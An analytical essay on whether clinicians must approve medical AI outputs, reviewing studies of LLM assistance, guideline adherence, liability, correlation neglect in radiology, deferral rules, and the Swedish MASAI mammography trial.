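An experiment at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria shows how much can depend on meeting the patient. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), health workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could then revise it after feedback from an LLM. They changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the assisted plans, but physicians at the clinics who examined and treated the same patients saw little or no improvement. Neither group knew which plans had LLM help. The LLM's advice reduced negative malaria tests but led to more negative tests for urinary infection and anaemia, and it did not significantly increase the detection of any of these conditions.

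The notes may have left out facts that the physicians on site could see, or the academics may have shared the LLM's preference for textbook plans. Either way, a plan can seem better to someone reading it without being better for the patient. The finding also weakens much of the evidence for AI's superiority, since most of that evidence comes from graders who read text.

AI models also don't always follow local practice. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, November 2026) turned *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work for clinicians, into several thousand written cases. Of these, 731 had two versions, one based on American guidance and one on international guidance. Seven of Google's Gemini models followed the American guidance more often, by an average of 11.1 percentage points. Some answers used British terms,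 such as the emergency number 999, but applied American criteria for diagnosis or treatment. When the researchers supplied the guidance for the right region, the difference fell to 5.4 points.

A hospital can answer this argument by giving the software the missing information, as that improvement suggests. From the chat alone, without the patient's record or a physical examination, AMIE listed up to seven possible diagnoses for each patient. The list included the right one for 88 of the 98 patients who also kept their appointments, and the first choice was right for 55. The chat also showed that two other patients wanted to discuss something different from the complaint on their charts. Software will have fewer of these gaps as it gains access to records, cameras and recordings of the consultation.

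Someone will still have to press on the patient's abdomen, but that person need not make the decision. A nurse could enter the findings for the AI to use, just as a laboratory sends results to a physician who never handles the blood sample. The AI may need a person to gather information it lacks, but this is a reason to give that person the final decision only if some of what they learn is hard to write down.

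### The patient's values and a practical plan

A diagnosis is usually right or wrong, but two patients with the same diagnosis may have good reasons to choose different treatments. In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, Andrew Parsons, a physician at the University of Virginia, describes two 68-year-old men with slow-growing prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation now, which risks incontinence and sexual problems, or have regular tests and treat the cancer only if it grows. Parsons cites a 15-year study of more than 82,000 men with early prostate cancer. Fewer than 3 in 100 died of the disease whichever option they chose, though the cancer was about twice as likely to spread in men who chose monitoring.

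Marcus is otherwise healthy and can't bear to leave a cancer untreated, so he chooses treatment. Tomas has advanced heart failure, which threatens his life sooner than the tumour does. He also saw what radiation did to a friend, so his doctor recommends monitoring. A more accurate diagnosis would not have helped either man choose.

Bergamaschi and colleagues measured how closely physicians' plans follow guidelines, which is a narrower outcome. Nine primary care physicians worked through 200 of the written cases, with one physician per case. They first wrote a plan using their usual references, then read a Gemini model's recommendation and could change the plan. A language model, calibrated against physicians' ratings, graded both versions. The share of plans that followed the guidelines, or made an acceptable alternative choice, rose from 50.5% to 70.0%. It doubled on specialist cases, from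 30.2% to 60.4%, and rose from about 61% to 74% on the clinic cases these physicians know best.

The unaided score makes the first plans look worse than they were. Only 2.0% contained a major fault, such as an unsafe dose or a missed sign of a life-threatening condition. Most of the others left something out, and more than half of the cases came from hospital or specialist medicine. The AI may also have helped less than the scores suggest. No comparison group revised its plans without AI, so the improvement may partly come from reviewing the plans a second time. The grading also penalised omissions more heavily than unnecessary tests, which favours an adviser that lists everything.

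The physicians did not accept all of the AI's advice. One rejected its suggestion to start a thyroid hormone before a confirmatory test. But in 4.0% of cases, the revised plan added an inappropriate test or treatment. The physicians also scored lower with AI (70.0%) than the Gemini models did on their own, which scored 71.6% to 83.1% on a larger set of 3,200 cases without web search. The comparison is rough because the cases differ, but a hospital that cared only about adherence would have some reason to leave physicians out of the decision.

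Adherence to guidelines is a poor measure of whether a plan suits someone like Tomas. As Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge, good care often departs from the guideline for one disease when the patient is old, has several diseases or wants something else. An LLM can also add tests to a plan without bearing their cost, which falls on the patient and the health service. On this point, Bergamaschi and colleagues cite the Boston clinic study, which compared how practical AMIE's plans and the clinicians' plans were.

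AMIE had written a management plan for every patient in that study, but neither the patients nor their clinicians saw it. After the appointments, three physicians compared it with the clinician's plan for each of the 98 patients, without being told which was which. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and more cost-effective. Some of the physicians may have recognised the AI's work. They guessed who had written which plan in 84% of cases, and about 70% of those guesses were right, so prejudice against AI could have influenced the ratings.

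The clinicians saw the patient and had the medical record and a transcript of the chat with AMIE, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that AMIE was right to keep more diagnoses open given this limited information, and more possible diagnoses call for more tests. If so, some of the clinicians' advantage came from better information and would shrink if AMIE could read the record. All the clinicians also had some help from AMIE, so the study can't show that an unaided clinician would have written the more practical plan. Alphabet, Google's parent company, funded both this study and the one on guidelines.

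Software can obtain local prices and the length of the waiting list for a scan, and it can prompt patients to say what they are afraid of. The clinician may also know less about the patient than Parsons assumes. The doctor in his example had looked after Tomas for years, but patients at the Boston clinic sometimes saw whichever clinician was free.

Parsons' argument therefore works best for decisions like the one Tomas faced, where different options suit different patients and someone has to discuss the options with them. Whether an X-ray is normal does not depend on what the patient values, so the argument is not a reason for a clinician to review that reading.

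### What patients want and what clinicians owe them

John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026) that he did not think people with chest pain would want an LLM to treat them in an emergency department.

Surveys give him some support. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, cite a Pew Research Center poll in which 60% of 11,004 American adults said they would be uncomfortable if their healthcare provider relied on AI for diagnosis and treatment. In another study they cite, patients' trust, satisfaction and willingness to follow treatment were highest with a physician alone, lower with a physician who used AI, and lowest with AI alone. Patients' unease is therefore a reason against AI assistance as well as full automation, and a hospital can't resolve it just by having a clinician sign the result.

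Patients also want explanations, but how much they want them depends on the question they are asked. In one survey, 57.8% were uncomfortable with a system that was more than 98% accurate but could not explain its output, and 76.6% were uncomfortable when its accuracy was 90%. Dermatology patients ranked explanation above accuracy. But when a British citizens' jury had to choose between a more accurate system and a more explainable one, between 86% and 92% preferred accuracy in healthcare. The jury's answer is more useful to a hospital because the jurors had to trade explainability against accuracy.

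Experience can change these attitudes. Patients at the Boston clinic viewed AI more favourably after a single chat with AMIE, and still did after seeing their clinician. But fewer than half thought it would keep their information confidential or that it seemed honest. The patients were volunteers with a laptop or desktop computer who knew a physician was watching, so others may be warier.

The duty to explain a decision holds whatever opinion polls show, because a patient can't properly consent to an operation without understanding why her surgeon recommends it. But involving a clinician does not guarantee an explanation. Hekler and Buettner point out that most diagnostic AI in use gives a result or a risk score without reasons. A clinician can explain what a high score means for the patient's treatment, but not why the software gave this patient a high score. Unless the clinician can justify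 the decision on other grounds, the patient can discuss it but won't learn the reasons for it.

### Oversight in law

The last argument is that when a decision harms someone, a person must answer for it. Software cannot apologise, lose a licence or pay compensation. Professional bodies give this argument great weight, and regulators have written some of it into law.

The European Union's AI Act treats most healthcare AI as high-risk, including software for triage, diagnostic support and recommending treatment. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias (accepting output that they should have rejected), and override or stop the system. The Act requires oversight in proportion to the risk. It requires two people to confirm a result before anyone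 acts on it only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, and it has no similar rule for diagnoses. A hospital could therefore comply with Article 14 without having a clinician approve each case, if its staff could monitor the system and step in.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including medical devices. Until then, the EU's existing rules on medical devices apply.

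American law gives developers a reason to keep a clinician involved. Since 2016, some software that advises clinicians has not counted as a medical device if the clinician can review the basis for each recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify for this exemption. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance on clinical decision support, keeping this test but applying it less strictly. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

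Under the exemption, the clinician is expected to catch problems that a regulator would otherwise have looked for. Hekler and Buettner give the sepsis model from Epic, a company that sells electronic health records, as an example of how this can go wrong. Hospitals could use the model without FDA review because it counted as decision support, so a clinician's presence was accepted in place of evidence that it worked. The model then performed poorly outside the setting where it was developed and caused alert fatigue among staff.

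The World Medical Association, which has no power to make law, takes a more flexible position than the AMA. Its *Statement on Artificial and Augmented Intelligence in Medical Care* (2025) accepts that AI may perform specific, well-defined tasks independently, "but always under human accountability". On this view, someone must answer for the AI's work but need not approve each decision in advance.

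Payment and liability rules are less settled. epocrates, a medical reference service, says in its summary of the *JAMA* essay that regulation and liability assume a supervising human. American billing codes already cover automated retinal diagnosis, so its claim that reimbursement has no category for care without a clinician is too sweeping. The supervision rules also have exceptions, such as Utah's waiver of state rules.

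### Liability for following or overruling the AI

In an American malpractice case, the court asks whether the clinician acted as a reasonable clinician would have. Very few courts have applied this test to AI advice. In principle, a clinician who follows bad advice can't simply blame the software, because a reasonable clinician might have seen that the advice was wrong. If she overrules good advice, the patient's lawyer can show that she had a warning and ignored it.

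In an experiment published in 2021, Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer asked 2,000 American adults to act as mock jurors and judge a physician whose choice of drug dose had harmed a patient. An AI system had advised either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the physician had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants judged her more favourably if she had followed advice to give the standard dose, but giving the standard dose against the AI's advice did not help her in the same way.

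In a 2025 study in *NEJM AI*, Michael Bernstein and colleagues asked participants about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable if an AI system had found the abnormality than if the AI had missed it too, even though the radiologist had made the same mistake in both cases.

Participants in both experiments read short summaries, whereas a real jury hears expert witnesses and argues over the verdict. Still, a clinician who expects jurors to think this way has a reason to agree with the AI even when she doubts it. This would undermine the first argument for keeping her in the decision, because a reviewer who is afraid to disagree won't correct many errors.

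### Blame without control

Critics of human oversight make a harsher objection, that the clinician can end up as a "moral crumple zone". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses this term for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash, the clinician takes the blame that might otherwise fall on the company that made the system or the hospital that bought it.

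Whether this describes a particular clinician depends on whether she had the time, information and authority to change the outcome. The physicians who supervised AMIE in Boston had all three. They watched each conversation from start to finish, were trained in when to intervene and could stop the chat immediately, so it would be fair to hold them responsible for a danger they saw and ignored.

The clinicians who later met the patients were less able to check AMIE's work. The research team sent them AMIE's transcript and summary before the appointment, but in 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, clinicians said they had not had a chance to read them. The study did not rely on these clinicians to supervise AMIE. If a hospital relied on them in routine care, about a quarter of the checks might never happen, even though the clinician's name would still be on the record.

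The objection therefore holds for nominal supervision, but not for every human in the loop. A hospital can give its reviewers real control, as the Boston team did, but that took one physician's full attention for every patient. A hospital that won't pay for this should not make reviewers answer for the AI's mistakes. The hospital chose the software and set the workload, and the manufacturer designed and tested the product, so both have more control than a reviewer with only seconds for each case. Making the hospital and manufacturer liable would satisfy the demand that someone be answerable and give them a reason to fix the system.

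### The case for letting the AI decide

Where clinicians are scarce, requiring one to approve every decision can make patients wait or go without care, so the WHO's acceptance of software in place of human readers for TB matters most in countries with few radiologists. Richer countries have delays too. Medical Economics describes a 2023 randomised trial in which people with type 2 diabetes used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while patients whose physicians adjusted the dose took more than 56.

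The physician and author Robert Wachter has predicted that care by AI alone will become medicine's "economy class", with AI-aided physicians for those who can afford them. Emanuel and colleagues reply that AI alone will be the better service. Even if they are wrong, AI alone may be better than no care. But the evidence is thinnest for places with few clinicians, where this argument is strongest. Bergamaschi and colleagues' guidelines came mainly from rich countries, and their models did worse on international guidance than on American guidance. The Boston study admitted only patients whose records listed English as their main language. A government could also use the software as a reason not to train the clinicians it lacks.

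Automation should also save money, since a clinician's time is expensive, but it is less clear whether the savings would reach the people who pay for healthcare. Kocher, Zhao and Duffy, in work summarised by the USC Schaeffer Center, argue that AI is more likely to raise total American spending in the short to medium term, because insurers still mostly pay for each service. A hospital would therefore earn more if its AI ordered more tests. The lower cost-effectiveness ratings of AMIE's plans suggest that this is a real risk, and if an AI acted alone, no clinician would remove the unnecessary tests.

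Consistency is another attraction. Software does not get tired at the end of a shift, and a hospital can inspect and correct one system more easily than the habits of a hundred doctors. But a fault in that system affects everyone who depends on it. When Bergamaschi and colleagues gave the models an outdated guideline, all seven followed current guidance less often than with no guideline. A hospital that forgot to update its reference library could make the same mistake with every patient.

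Some opponents of AI doctors accept automation for simpler work. In *Beyond autonomy*, Bagci (2026) argues that medicine needs AI teammates and should stop pursuing full autonomy. But he accepts autonomy for high-volume, low-risk tasks, such as reporting normal chest X-rays, though not for complex diagnoses or treatment decisions. He and Emanuel therefore disagree mostly about how many tasks AI should take over, and how soon.

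Emanuel and his co-authors concede that most of their evidence comes from simulations, and that physicians have matched or beaten AI in some recent studies, including on patients with atypical symptoms. Ranji adds in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that medicine's long experience of trying to improve the quality of care is a reason for caution. According to the essay, rules on liability, regulation and payment also make it hard to test AI alone with real patients. These rules partly explain the lack of such tests, so the lack doesn't show whether AI can work alone.

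### Which reasons better models will weaken

Better models will most directly weaken the argument that clinicians catch the AI's errors. As the AI makes fewer mistakes, the reviewer has fewer to correct and more correct answers to wrongly change. The argument that clinicians know things the AI doesn't will also weaken, but more slowly, because that requires hospitals to connect the software to records, local guidelines and examination findings, as well as better models. The same applies to the argument that clinicians make more practical plans. If AMIE's plans were less practical because it lacked information, access to the record could remove much of the clinicians' advantage.

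Even with a more accurate model, Marcus and Tomas would still want different things, and someone would still have to compensate a patient whom the AI harmed. Many patients also ask for a person or an explanation, and accuracy alone doesn't provide either, although patients may come to ask for them less often.

These lasting reasons seldom require a clinician to approve every output. A hospital or manufacturer can take responsibility for an automated X-ray reading, and a patient who wants to discuss the result can ask to see a clinician. Once good evidence shows that the software misses no more disease than radiologists do, the case for having a radiologist read every normal film becomes weak. Tomas still has a strong reason to involve a clinician even if the AI's predictions are perfect, because he has to decide which risks he would rather live with and may want help from someone who knows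 him.

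## Deciding which cases go to the AI, the clinician or both

If a clinician doesn't have to approve every output, a hospital can leave some cases to the AI, keep others for clinicians and have both judge the rest. Having both judge every case seems cautious, but whether it is also more accurate depends on how often the AI and the clinician make the same mistakes and how well the clinician can tell which is right when they disagree.

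### The accuracy of a combined answer

With a yes-or-no diagnosis, such as whether an X-ray shows pneumonia, there are four possibilities: both are right, only the AI is right, only the clinician is right, or both are wrong. When both are wrong they have given the same answer, so nothing prompts the clinician to think again. The pair's accuracy is therefore:

pair's accuracy = share both get right + p × (share only the AI gets right) + q × (share only the clinician gets right)

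Here p is how often the clinician adopts the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and q is how often she keeps her own answer when only she is right.

Suppose the AI is right in 90% of cases and the clinician in 80%, and she makes the better choice in 70% of their disagreements, whoever is right. If their errors are independent, both are right in 72% of cases (0.9 × 0.8). If the same faint shadows tend to mislead them both, their errors overlap, and the shares might look like the second row:

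| Errors | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the clinician right | Both wrong | Pair's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 72% | 18% | 8% | 2% | 90.2% |
| Overlapping | 78% | 12% | 2% | 8% | 87.8% |

If the clinician's and the AI's errors are independent, the pair is only slightly more accurate than the AI alone. If their errors overlap, the pair is less accurate than the AI alone, even though both are as accurate as before and the clinician is just as good at judging when to override the AI. In every 100 cases with overlapping errors, she has only 2 chances to correct the AI and 12 chances to reject a right answer. She corrects 1.4 wrong answers and rejects 3.6 right ones, so the pair gets 2.2 fewer cases right than the AI would alone.

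If the clinician always sided with whichever of the two was right when they disagreed, the pair would be 98% accurate with independent errors, but only 92% accurate with overlapping ones. A clinician who can't tell who is right, and follows the AI in 70% of disagreements, has a p of 0.7 but a q of only 0.3. The pair would then be 87% accurate, even with independent errors.

A hospital that knows only the two accuracy figures therefore can't predict how well the clinician and the AI will do together. It can find the four shares by having clinicians and the AI judge the same past cases separately. To find p and q, it also has to show clinicians the AI's answers and record which of their own answers they change.

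### When both rely on the same evidence

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models the same problem in terms of evidence. In the model, the clinician and the AI each draw clues from a common pool, and the overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the clinician already has. The overlap is high if both look at the same X-ray, and low if the AI analyses thousands of old records while the clinician examines the patient.

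The clinician in the model knows how reliable each opinion is, but treats the two as independent even when they rest on the same clues. Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. Suppose a rare disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and the clinician and the AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. After one flag, the chance of disease is 6.5%. After two flags based on separate evidence, it is 83.1%. But if both had read the same image and always flagged the same people, the chance after two flags would still be 6.5%. A clinician who took the AI's agreement for independent confirmation would think it was 83.1%, and might start treatment.

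The model measures the size of an error by its square. Let *b*, *h* and *a* stand for the precision of general background knowledge, of the clinician's information and of the AI's information, and let λ be the overlap. The expected errors are:

clinician alone = 1 ÷ (b + h)

AI alone = 1 ÷ (b + a)

clinician with AI = 1 ÷ T + 2λa ÷ T², where T = b + h + a

In the last line, 1 ÷ T is the error the pair would have if their information were truly separate, and the other term is the penalty for overlap. Setting *b* and *h* to 1 shows which arrangement is most accurate as the AI's precision (*a*) rises:

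| Overlap | Clinician alone is best | The two together are best | AI alone is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | never | up to 1.55 | above 1.55 |
| 67% | below 0.68 | 0.68 to 1.10 | above 1.10 |
| 85% | below 1 | never | above 1 |

Amin and colleagues use "augmentation" for cases where the AI improves the clinician's decisions and "impairment" for cases where it makes them worse. At 67% overlap, a weak AI impairs the clinician, a somewhat better one produces complementarity, and a strong one should work alone. At 85%, combining the two is never best, however strong the AI is. The pair that scored 87.8% with overlapping errors shows augmentation without complementarity.

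In every row, the AI alone is more accurate than the AI and clinician together once the AI is good enough. That result depends on assuming that clinicians never learn to discount evidence they share with the AI. A clinician who discounted it perfectly would never do worse with the AI's opinion than without it, and the AI alone would never be more accurate than the two together. Training clinicians to ask what the AI has seen that they haven't, or training the AI to find what clinicians miss, could therefore postpone the point at which automation becomes more accurate.

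A hospital could not use the thresholds in the table, because the model concerns numerical estimates rather than yes-or-no diagnoses, and Amin and colleagues leave measuring overlap in real medical tasks to future work. The model does explain why the same software might help in one department and do harm in another.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Radiologists do seem to double-count shared evidence. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 Stanford patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray either alone or with the AI's probability for each abnormality, the patient's clinical history, or both. They gave their own probability for each abnormality and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Five experienced chest radiologists from Mount Sinai supplied the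 reference answers, so "accuracy" here means agreement with that panel.

The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 that used only the X-ray. On the two main abnormalities in the study, it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined the AI's probability with the radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them.

The radiologists did not achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their estimates about 18% closer to the AI's but did not make them more accurate on average, and it slowed them down by about 4%. The clinical history did help, reducing the average distance from the panel's answer by 4%, so the radiologists could make good use of some kinds of extra information.

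The average effect of AI assistance combines benefits in some cases with harms in others. Assistance helped when the AI put the probability of an abnormality close to zero, and did harm when that probability was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who were unsure and hurt those who were already confident that the patient did not have the abnormality.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes, automation neglect and correlation neglect. Automation neglect means giving correct AI output less weight than its accuracy deserves. On a scale where 1 is full weight, the radiologists gave their own evidence 0.88 and the AI's 0.26. Automation neglect alone could not have made their decisions worse, because a radiologist who adjusts her assessment too little in the right direction still improves it. Correlation neglect can lead her to adjust it in the wrong direction.

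Suppose an abnormality appears on 15% of X-rays. A radiologist sees a shadow and puts the probability at 50%, then learns that the AI gave 30%. Because 30% is twice the usual rate, she will raise her estimate if she treats the AI's result as independent evidence. But the AI analysed the same shadow and gave it a lower probability than she did, so she should probably lower her estimate. The researchers calculated that treating the AI's evidence as independent implied a change in the wrong direction in 22.5% of radiologists' assessments.

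They then worked out who should read which X-rays. For airspace opacity, a white patch where something other than air fills part of the lung, they assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient and the AI costs nothing. They inferred from the radiologists' decisions that a false alarm is about half as costly as a miss. If a miss costs less than $100, the AI should read almost everything. As the cost of a miss rises, the share of cases that involve a radiologist levels off at 51%, and in most of those the radiologist should not see the AI's probability. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with AI. Even then, if a miss cost $10,000, 21% would go to the AI alone, because a radiologist would not change the decision.

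The experiment is good evidence against showing the AI's output on every X-ray, but weaker evidence for any particular division of the work. The allocation was calculated rather than tested in a hospital, and the AI is old. The radiologists had only a short introduction to it, with 50 example cases, and months of feedback might have corrected some of their mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues also caution that the result may not hold for generative AI. An LLM that explains its reasoning gives the clinician something to check, unlike a probability alone.

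Radiologists responded very differently to AI, and about 48% of them improved with it. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) analyzed data from 140 of the radiologists across 15 diagnostic tasks. They found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict who benefited. According to Agarwal and colleagues, accuracy without AI isn't a reliable predictor either, though a 2026 analysis by Daniel Martin found larger gains among radiologists who had a realistic idea of their own accuracy. A hospital therefore shouldn't assume that AI will help its junior doctors but not its senior ones. It would have to compare each radiologist's work with and without the AI.

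### Three ways to separate the roles

Pranav Rajpurkar of Harvard, who worked on both of these studies, and the physician Eric Topol of Scripps Research argue in a *Radiology* editorial that AI and radiologists should mostly do different things. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* describes three forms of role separation from the editorial.

In the AI-first form, the AI does early work such as assembling the relevant history from the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the image. The Boston clinic used AMIE in much the same way, to take histories before appointments. In the doctor-first form, the radiologist interprets the image and the AI then drafts the report or suggests follow-up. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* (Ramesh, Manickavel and colleagues, 2026) describes another example from a talk by Rajpurkar, in which a system called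 ReXplain turns a radiologist's findings into a video explanation for the patient. Under case allocation, the AI handles some cases, radiologists handle others, and both work on the rest.

A department can use more than one form. Rajpurkar suggests that a trauma centre might use AI first for chest X-rays overnight, then switch to doctor first when it is teaching residents, who need to practise reading images for themselves.

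AI-first and doctor-first arrangements divide the steps of a single case, so the AI and the doctor don't both answer the same question. But the radiologist still depends on the AI's work. If the AI's summary of the records leaves out an old cancer, she may read the image without knowing to look for its return. Instead of checking the AI's answer to her own question, she has to check its summary, so she needs easy access to the original records.

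The experiment with 227 radiologists mainly supports case allocation, because it compared the AI with radiologists at each level of probability the AI assigned. It did not test summaries or report drafting. Rajpurkar and Topol ask for pilot programmes that test all three forms and measure accuracy, efficiency and patient outcomes.

Rajpurkar has also proposed a more specific way to allocate cases. As Ramesh and colleagues describe it, the AI would read the cases in which it is confident. Clinicians would read the rest and see the AI's assessment only when they were unsure. Rajpurkar reported that error fell by 10 percentage points when the clinician was uncertain and the AI was confident.

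### How deferral works

The usual way to allocate cases is deferral, a rule by which the AI passes a case to a clinician, typically because its confidence is low. The AI estimates each patient's probability of disease, and an estimate near 0% or 100% counts as confident.

In the earlier example, the AI is right in 90% of cases and the clinician in 80%. Suppose the AI is confident in 80 of every 100 cases and gets 95% of those right, but only 70% of the other 20. If the clinician is right in 80% of both groups, the hospital can leave the 80 confident cases to the AI and give her the other 20. Together they get 76 + 16 = 92 cases right, more than the 90.2% for the pair with independent errors. She also reads only a fifth of the cases and never has to judge when the AI is wrong.

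The gain disappears if the cases that are hard for the AI are just as hard for her. If she were right in only 65% of the uncertain cases, the total would be 89, and the hospital would do better to leave everything to the AI. Low confidence from the AI therefore justifies deferral only if the clinician is better at those cases, or at least has access to information that would make her better.

The hospital next has to decide how confident the AI must be to decide alone, which depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose a false alarm does 1 unit of harm, a missed disease does 20, and a clinician's reading does 0.3, counting both her time and her own mistakes. If the AI reports "no disease", the expected harm is 20 times the probability of disease, which is below 0.3 only when that probability is under 1.5%. If it reports "disease", the expected harm is the probability that the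 patient is healthy, which is below 0.3 only when the probability of disease is over 70%. The AI should therefore decide alone below 1.5% and above 70%, and pass everything in between to the clinician. The hospital needs separate cut-offs because ruling a disease out requires much more certainty than ruling it in.

These thresholds work only if the AI's probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that among 1,000 patients given a 1% probability, about 10 have the disease. If 30 of them have it, leaving those patients to the AI causes an expected harm of 0.6 per patient, twice the cost of having the clinician read the case. A good ROC score doesn't show that an AI is well calibrated, because halving every probability would ruin the calibration but leave the score unchanged.

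Calibration can also differ between hospitals because their scanners, patients or disease prevalence differ. Before using a deferral rule, a hospital should run the AI on its own recent cases and compare both the AI's and the clinicians' answers with the confirmed diagnoses, separately for each range of predicted probability. If a hospital checks 300 cases that the AI would have cleared and finds no missed disease, the true miss rate could still be about 1%. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the hospital would need about 3,000 such cases without a miss. It should repeat the check whenever the software, equipment or mix of patients changes.

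### From CoDoC to language models

In 2023, Google DeepMind described CoDoC, a well-known early deferral system, in *Nature Medicine*. CoDoC is an add-on to an existing diagnostic AI and does not need the images. It used the AI's scores for past patients, the clinicians' decisions and the confirmed diagnoses to estimate the scores at which clinicians had been more reliable than the AI. For a new patient, it uses the AI's score to choose between the AI's answer and a clinician's.

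On past mammograms from a British screening programme, CoDoC gave 25% fewer false positives than the usual reading by two radiologists, with the same rate of missed cancers. It would also have reduced the clinicians' workload by 66%. These figures assume that radiologists would read the deferred cases just as well if they no longer read the others.

Newer systems apply deferral to large language models (LLMs), whose answers do not come with a simple probability of disease. *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents HetMedAgent, a system for decisions about heart patients. Specialist models first turn an electrocardiogram and an ultrasound scan of the heart into written findings. An LLM then combines the findings with the patient's history and proposes a decision. The system calculates an uncertainty score, which rises when the specialist models are less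 confident, when their findings conflict, and when the steps of the LLM's reasoning fit together poorly. If the score exceeds a threshold, a clinician reviews the case. The system adjusts the threshold over time using clinicians' feedback.

Without a clinician, HetMedAgent had areas under the ROC curve of 0.87 for assessing risk, 0.80 for finding the cause and 0.73 for judging severity. The best competing system scored 0.82, 0.75 and 0.69. These figures show that specialist models improve the proposals, but they don't show whether the system defers the right cases to a clinician.

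The uncertainty score is also harder to interpret than a probability of disease. It takes each specialist's confidence from the probabilities of the words in its finding, but a model can assign high probabilities to the words of a wrong sentence. Reasoning can also be coherent but start from a false premise. Wang and colleagues note that calibrated probabilities on a common scale are not available for such written findings. A hospital could still use the score, but it would first have to check on its own patients how often decisions with low uncertainty scores are wrong.

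### Breast screening in Sweden

The fullest test of risk-based allocation with real patients is the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial, or MASAI. In Swedish screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score that determined whether one or two radiologists read it, so the AI never read a mammogram alone. According to Lund University, the software also marked suspicious findings for the radiologists.

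Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual double reading. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) reports that, in the first results, AI support reduced the number of readings by 44% and increased the number of cancers detected by 29%. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* adds that false positives did not increase. The reduction in readings is close to the 50% a programme would get by dropping the second reader.

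Screening can find slow-growing tumours that would never have caused trouble, so finding more cancers does not necessarily help patients. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers found after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening. Screening either missed these cancers or came too early to find them. If screening with AI support found mostly harmless tumours, or if a single reader missed dangerous ones, the rate would not fall and might rise.

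Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, reported the final results in *The Lancet*:

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers at stage T2 or above (generally over 2 cm) | 38 | 48 |
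| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI support if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with double reading. The rate was 12% lower, with a confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the trial narrowly met its target. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) lists the 12% reduction among its main points, but it also quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was not large enough to show superiority, and the confidence interval is consistent with no reduction. The counts of invasive and larger tumours were also lower with AI support, but Gommers and colleagues present them only as descriptive.

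The increase in sensitivity is better supported. It held for invasive cancers but not for in-situ ones, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and in many cases might never do so. The additional detections are therefore less likely to have been mostly harmless tumours.

MASAI is good evidence that a screening programme with two readers can use AI to decide which mammograms need a second reading. It can't show how much of the benefit came from this allocation, because the radiologists in the AI group also saw the software's marks. The higher sensitivity may come mainly from the marks and the lower workload mainly from the allocation. A country where only one radiologist reads each mammogram has no second reading to save, so it could gain at most the benefit of the marks. The trial also did not test leaving low-risk mammograms unread.

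### What an allocation rule can miss

Deferral does not protect patients when the AI is confidently wrong. If the software mistakes a tumour for normal tissue, it gives the mammogram a low score. In MASAI, a radiologist still read mammograms with low scores. Under a rule that left them to the AI, no radiologist would have the chance to notice the tumour, and it would go undetected until it caused symptoms or the next screening found it.

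A score also can't reflect information the AI did not receive. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a white patch on an X-ray, which may be fluid, pus or blood. Pneumonia is the likely cause if the patient has a persistent cough, but cancer is more likely if there is no cough. A classifier that receives only the image gives the same score in both cases, so a rule based on that score treats them alike. The hospital can add simple exceptions to the rule, such as sending any woman who reports a lump to a clinician, whatever the score.

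Most rules also deal with one disease at a time, as the TB software does, and a film that shows no sign of one disease may show another. If the AI could safely clear 80% of films for each of three unrelated conditions, it could clear only about 51% for all three, and a radiologist would have to read the rest. Savings calculated for one disease will therefore be smaller in a general clinic.

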